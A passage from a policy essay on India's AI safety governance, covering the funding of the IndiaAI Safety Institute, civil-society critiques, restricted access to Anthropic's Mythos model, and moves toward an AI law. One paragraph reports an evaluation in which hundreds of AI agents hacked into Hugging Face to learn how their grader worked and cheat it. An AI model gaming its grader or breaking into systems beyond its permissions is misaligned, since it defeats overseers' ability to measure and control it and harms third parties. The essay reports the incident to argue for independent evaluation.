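The complaint about resources also looks stronger now. The guidelines recommend "adequate resources" for the institute but don't specify an amount. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, includes the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. The whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets 20.46 crore rupees (roughly $2.4 million), which is 0.2% of the total and a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads and contingencies. The pillar also funds research projects, not just the institute. The government may have found more money elsewhere,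 but on these figures the institute could not employ many people who can audit a large public system.

A statute would help with independence but would not guarantee it. The planned Data Protection Board has a statute behind it, yet Sriya Sridhar had criticised its weakening. Much would depend on who appoints the institute's head, who can dismiss that person and who sets the budget.

The Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bengaluru, was more willing to work within the government's design. In *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) accepted that the draft's reasons for not creating statutory bodies were "valid considerations" and asked for safeguards instead. They wanted officials in a secretariat housed in MeitY to be able to make decisions autonomously, industry's share of the experts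 to be capped, experts to disclose their affiliations, and civil society to have members too. RegHorizon, in its *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), warned that a secretariat supervised by MeitY might favour AI projects belonging to the government or large technology companies.

These comments concern a secretariat that MeitY never created, but they apply equally to its successors. Industry representatives hold three of the six places on the expert committee, and civil society holds none.

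Mohandas and colleagues also criticised the plan for an incident database, because incidents are reported only after the harm has happened. They wanted risk assessments before deployment. They pointed out that government departments often use systems that others built, and may not understand them well enough to recognise their risks. They also suggested audits, citing a survey in which 77% of Indian healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said they already audited or evaluated their data privacy and security. Many organisations would therefore be familiar with auditing, although a data-security audit does not show whether a system makes wrong decisions about people.

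The two groups agree on most practical points. Both want outside scrutiny of AI systems, checks before deployment and a larger role for civil society, and both fear that making public services digital by default will exclude people who lack internet access or digital skills. They differ mainly over the law. The foundation wants Parliament to create enforceable duties, while the Centre for Internet & Society asked in March 2025 for better checks inside an advisory structure.

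### The government's reasons

The drafting committee argued that many AI harms are already illegal. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and data protection law covers training models on personal data without consent. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law, given its assessment of the risks at the time. It preferred to have each field's regulator oversee uses of AI in that field, such as the Reserve Bank in finance.

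The guidelines start with voluntary measures mainly because these can change quickly with the technology and can produce evidence for binding rules later. The same thinking lies behind the proposed incident database, which would take reports without threatening penalties. This could well bring in more reports, since a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report an incident.

The government also emphasises a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into software. The Press Information Bureau (2025) presented this as an alternative to relying only on laws or market forces. In one Indian system, for instance, personal data moves only when a digital token records the person's consent. This system can control who sees a record, but it cannot detect that the record wrongly describes a poor family as rich. Mohandas and colleagues cite a blockchain land-records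 programme in Andhra Pradesh that had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

The case for relying on existing law is strongest where the law already forbids the result and an agency enforces it, as with deepfake fraud, and weaker where victims may not know that software was involved. The government's own explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), concedes that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable and that users often have no effective way to seek redress. In October, Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw had since said AI must be regulated. By early December, however, the promised consultation paper was late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

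### When the state runs the system

The voluntary measures in the guidelines depend heavily on reputation and peer pressure. A bank with an unfair lending model may lose customers to a competitor, but a family that depends on subsidised grain can't switch to another food department. This is a large part of why the Internet Freedom Foundation worries most about welfare and policing. It warns that people who rely on the state for essential services could become test subjects for risky systems.

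Another problem is that the guidelines do not require a public register of the algorithms that welfare departments and police forces use. The foundation adds that a recent amendment has weakened India's right-to-information law, and that the law does not cover the private non-profit behind Digi Yatra, an airport facial-recognition scheme. It also wants people to have a right to a human alternative in essential services, and an ombudsman or tribunal for harms caused by algorithms.

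Suppose a state food department buys software to find fraudulent ration cards. The software confuses two women with similar names and cancels the card of the one who is entitled to grain. It makes the same mistake with thousands of other families. The foundation notes that failed biometric matches can already cut people off from food rations.

The department could refuse to share the software and its records. If it shared them and the institute found the fault, the institute could advise the department to stop cancelling cards and could send a risk assessment to the two committees. The governance group's job of ensuring accountability refers to "firms", which fits the software's vendor better than the department. The group can also classify uses of AI as "deploy", "pilot" or "defer", so it could recommend deferring this one. But a MeitY official said that both committees' role was "only to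 advise the government", according to Infinity Compliance's *‘Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation’*, so the department could ignore the advice and keep cancelling cards.

In finance, the next step would be clear because the Reserve Bank can order a bank to fix a faulty system. The guidelines' illustrative list of regulators also covers insurance, telecoms and health, but it includes no regulator for food rations. Ministries are supposed to enforce the rules and handle complaints in their own fields, which in this case could leave the food department enforcing the rules on its own software.

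Other laws do give the woman some recourse. Under the National Food Security Act of 2013, she can complain to a district grievance officer and appeal to a State Food Commission, which can also open an inquiry on its own initiative. She can also ask a high court to order the department to restore her card. The foundation wants AI policy to refer explicitly to the constitutional rights to equality and to life and liberty partly because courts can enforce them against the state. So someone could compel the department to act, but the institute's finding would not start that process. The woman may never learn that software cancelled her card, or that the institute has found thousands of similar cases.

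A power to halt the system would fix this only if the institute used it carefully. If the software also authorised the monthly distribution of grain, switching it off could stop everyone's grain. The institute would need to be able to stop only the cancellations, or to send disputed cases to a human official while families kept receiving grain.

The argument that an institute without powers gets better access is also much weaker for government departments than for private companies. Even without an AI law, the central government can instruct its own departments to open their systems to the institute, publish its findings and reply by a deadline. State governments manage the ration lists, so the central government would probably have to negotiate the same terms with them or attach those terms to central funding.

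## 2026: should India test frontier models itself?

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the fourth of the summits that began at Bletchley Park, which the Indian government called the AI Impact Summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie India collection, describes the change of emphasis as a move from safety to impact. Some months before the summit, Trisha Ray had pointed out for the Atlantic Council that the IndiaAI Safety Institute was "notably absent so far" from the agenda.

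Seven weeks after the summit, Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. India spent most of the year trying to get access to it, and whether India should test such models became a much more practical question.

### A network for countries without institutes

On 20 February Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, presented the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. Aneja said that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon, so their research groups and civil society organisations should pool their skills and argue together for a bigger say in global rules. The founding partners include a responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras and groups from other countries, such as ITS Rio in Brazil.

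Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five planned projects: tests of AI in many languages, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments buying AI, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI tools for health workers. Aneja argued for leaving this work to local groups because they see problems a laboratory would miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example that in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI health adviser could miss an emergency.

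A network can share the method for finding such phrases, but each language needs its own list. Hindustan Times' *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* similarly objects that global discussions often treat the Global South as a monolith. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, worried that several AI safety networks were starting at once. He wanted them to coordinate and concentrate on problems that no country could solve alone.

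Pooling also does little to give outsiders access to models before release. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission hoped the network would help hold AI companies to two promises they had just made in New Delhi: to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of performance in many languages. Neither promise lets an outsider examine a dangerous model before release. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", and that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of safety institutes.

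### Locked out of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and had exploited one of them, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic gave the model to a few dozen organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Build, Not Buy*, an essay for Carnegie India, Bhandari (2026) puts the number at roughly forty, all American except Britain's safety institute.

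India was not on the list. ThePrint's April opinion piece *AI model Claude Mythos has alarmed the US* (2026) urged the government to start with a phone call rather than a committee. By the end of that month, Indian officials were talking to both Anthropic and the US government.

In June the problem spread to ordinary users, when the US government imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5, and ordered the company to keep them from foreign nationals. Bhandari notes that the order on Fable 5 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the Indian government responded by asking NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. Fable 5 returned to India on 1 July, but *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026)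 reported that Mythos 5 was still restricted to the original Glasswing participants.

Meanwhile, CERT-In, the national computer emergency response agency within MeitY, had set up a "war room" where AI models other than Mythos searched software for flaws. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, called this a "dry run" for Mythos in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). He estimated that the substitutes were 60–70% as capable, but the reports do not explain what the percentage measures. If it is the share of flaws they can find, the ones they miss may well be the most serious, since Mythos stands out for combining several small weaknesses into one attack.

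On 3 November MeitY officials said CERT-In had gained access to Mythos. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes them saying they would go slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". They did not say what the danger was, but one obvious risk is exposing the code of sensitive Indian systems to a foreign company's model.

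### Finding flaws is not evaluating the model

Much of the commentary on Mythos does not distinguish between getting access to the model, using it to find flaws in Indian software, and evaluating the model itself. CERT-In now has access and reportedly plans to look for flaws. None of the reports describes an Indian evaluation of Mythos.

If CERT-In gave Mythos the code of a payments system, the model would return a list of suspected flaws, and engineers would check each one and fix the real ones. India would then have a safer payments system but would have learned little about Mythos. An evaluator would instead give the model tasks with known answers and count how many it solved, try to get it to bypass its safeguards, and check whether it broke out of the test environment. Those results help a government decide who should use the model and how fast everyone else must fix their software.

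Britain's institute tested Mythos Preview within a week of the April announcement, using expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. The model succeeded 73% of the time. India can read that result for free, but it doesn't show how Mythos performs on software that only India uses, or whether the safeguards hold when someone asks in Hindi or Tamil for help with an attack.

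CERT-In could do a small part of an evaluation through its existing work. It could run Mythos and the substitutes on the same code, including code with flaws it already knows about, and record what each model found, what it missed and how many false alarms it raised. That would replace Krishnan's estimate with a measurement, but it would cover only one skill and would not test how Mythos behaves unsupervised.

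### Negotiate for access, or build something to offer?

In May, Rudra Chaudhuri, who had moved from Carnegie India to become vice president of the Observer Research Foundation, argued for negotiation in *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri 2026). He expected America's treaty allies to get access first. India is not a treaty ally, and it had taken enormous effort, and finally a push from the White House, for it to get export waivers for jet engines and drones. He therefore proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", a standing agreement on the assurances India would give in return for access to the most advanced American models.

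Chaudhuri considered the alternatives poor. He put comparable Chinese models seven to eighteen months behind, and thought it almost reckless to use China's proprietary models to inspect Indian systems, given the two countries' disputed border. India's own models were not yet good enough. The June export controls, imposed after he made this argument, strengthened it by showing that Washington could cut off a model overnight. But he left the content of the assurances to the negotiators and did not propose that India evaluate the models it receives.

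Researchers at the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, also wanted early access but thought India had more to bargain with. Their paper, *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, points to more than 2,100 "global capability centres", the Indian offices where foreign companies run much of their engineering and support. Many belong to companies in Project Glasswing, and an attack on an Indian city's power supply would hurt those companies too. That gives American companies a reason to want India protected, but it gives India less leverage over the US government, which, it emerged in June, decided on access.

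The same brief proposes a task force under the National Cyber Security Coordinator to track models that could be used for attacks and prepare responses for the operators of critical infrastructure. The task force would need outside researchers, because the government "lacks sufficient in-house frontier AI expertise". This is close to the work of a safety institute, but the brief never mentions the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The proposal is also meant to avoid creating another permanent body, which is odd because new models keep arriving and people need years to learn how to test them.

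Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, links testing to access most directly. He argues that India's large market did not earn it early access to Mythos, but that safety institutes, testing frameworks and secure computing systems might have. Britain's institute was the only foreign body on the list, which fits his argument. But Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered more. CERT-In's access in November suggests that a country can gain access without an established record of evaluating frontier models, although it took India almost seven months.

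Most of Bhandari's essay is about hardware. India had assembled about 38,000 graphics processors by late 2025 but had bought them abroad, and he wants it to make something the big AI powers will need, such as advanced chip packaging. That could give India leverage in a future dispute, though not soon. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) doubts that India can build everything itself, and favours open-source models and wider use of AI instead. It compares the IndiaAI Mission's budget of about $1.2 billion over five years with the $91 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on capital investment in 2025 alone.

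India would need to understand foreign models even if it had a first-rate model of its own, because an attacker can use an American or Chinese model against an Indian bank whether or not anyone in India uses that model.

### The case for Indian evaluators

Lalitagauri Kulkarni argued in an August column for Business Standard, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), that India should be able to assess frontier models and determine when they are safe enough for its own conditions. The Reserve Bank had just identified AI as a new operational risk to the financial system. The column also mentions the Unified Payments Interface, India's instant-payment network, along with telecoms and healthcare. If India could assess models, the Reserve Bank could decide which ones Indian banks may use. It could not control what attackers use, but could warn banks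 about what to expect.

In September, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called India's governance design thoughtful but said the country still needed "an operational layer of experts" who independently measure, monitor and inspect. Ravindran had led the drafting of the governance guidelines, which had given the institute the jobs of testing and risk assessment ten months earlier.

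Ravindran and Joshi were responding to an accident during an evaluation. A leading AI lab had given a model nearly 900 security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had ever solved. About 1,200 copies of the model, working as agents, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. Their goal was to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat it more convincingly. The lab had switched off the safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and had no other monitoring to detect what the agents were doing. It took about two months to fully establish what had happened.

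This is a strong argument against relying on companies to test their own models. But an Indian evaluator could lose control of a model in the same way. Testing would need an isolated network, round-the-clock human monitoring and a shutdown plan. Few university departments could safely take that on.

### "Overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models"

Some people in industry think the focus on frontier models is misplaced. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, says India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He would keep rules for models voluntary but make rules for their use binding in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would reconsider if an Indian lab trained a model at frontier scale or if a deployed system caused systemic harm. Analysts cited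 in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly say that managing the spread of AI is a more immediate concern for India than slowing frontier development.

This argument is sensible for credit or hiring. A bank that rejects a loan in India is subject to Indian law, and a regulator can inspect its decisions without asking the US government. The argument fails for cyberattacks, because the attacker may be abroad and will ignore any Indian rule about deployment.

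Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. He is a testing specialist with a professional interest in more testing, but he also sees a gap in Mangalwedhe's position. He argues that foreign models come with their own biases, so India needs to test them for bias by language, accent, caste and religion even if it never trains a model itself. Mangalwedhe agrees that the immediate need is independent testing and that another set of principles can wait.

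A similar split appeared after President Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety pact on 29 September. Industry experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted an Indian framework suited to the country's languages, scale and focus on applications, but they disagreed about whether a voluntary framework would be enough.

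### Does India have an institute?

On 1 October 2026, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, twenty months after the IT minister had announced one. A week earlier, Business Standard had written that the government had already established it. Official texts are also inconsistent. In May 2025 IndiaAI described the institute as established, but that November the guidelines recommended setting it up.

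Both descriptions can be partly right, depending on what counts as an institute. The original design was a virtual hub with partner institutions, and the government has funded thirteen research projects under the same programme. India has an institute in that sense, but Ravindran and Joshi's article suggests that in September it still lacked a team of evaluators like Britain's, who can test a new model and report on its dangers. Reports of the Mythos work name CERT-In and MeitY but not the institute.

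The budget supports the same conclusion. The IndiaAI Mission's safety budget is about 4 crore rupees a year, unless the government has added to it. If the institute spent all of that on staff at 40 lakh rupees a year each (about $47,000, a guess at the cost of a good security engineer), it could employ ten people. India was also still outside the international network in mid-2026, although under the guidelines the institute is supposed to represent India there.

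Joining the network would help Indian evaluators learn methods and compare results. It would probably not let them test a restricted model, because the developer and, since June, the US government decide who gets access. Membership, pooling and an Indian laboratory therefore solve different problems. A pooled effort such as Aneja's could test released models in dozens of languages, but it too would need permission to examine a model like Mythos.

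### The law that might settle it

The government moved towards an AI law in the second half of 2026. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing law had dealt well enough with early concerns such as deepfakes, but that the time had probably come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. He called safety its most important point, also listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills, and said industry had to take "the primary responsibility", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

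EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that by 23 October he was saying AI's risks now warranted a law. Months earlier, the government had said it did not need one covering every sector.

Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that would benefit India and set an example for other emerging economies. MeitY officials sounded more cautious in November, preferring to let each sector's regulator act first because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". The telecoms regulator had just proposed that operators set up AI safety committees and report serious incidents.

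Vaishnaw's themes do not cover who would test models or what access the testers would have. A law could give the institute a right to examine any model sold in India, but could not make Anthropic hand over a model that the US government had forbidden it to export. The government has more control over its own purchases. Vaishnaw also said in October that government departments would buy AI only from a panel of selected firms. MeitY could make passing the institute's tests a condition of joining that panel, probably without a new law.

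The consultation paper was due by 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that it was still delayed, and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models.
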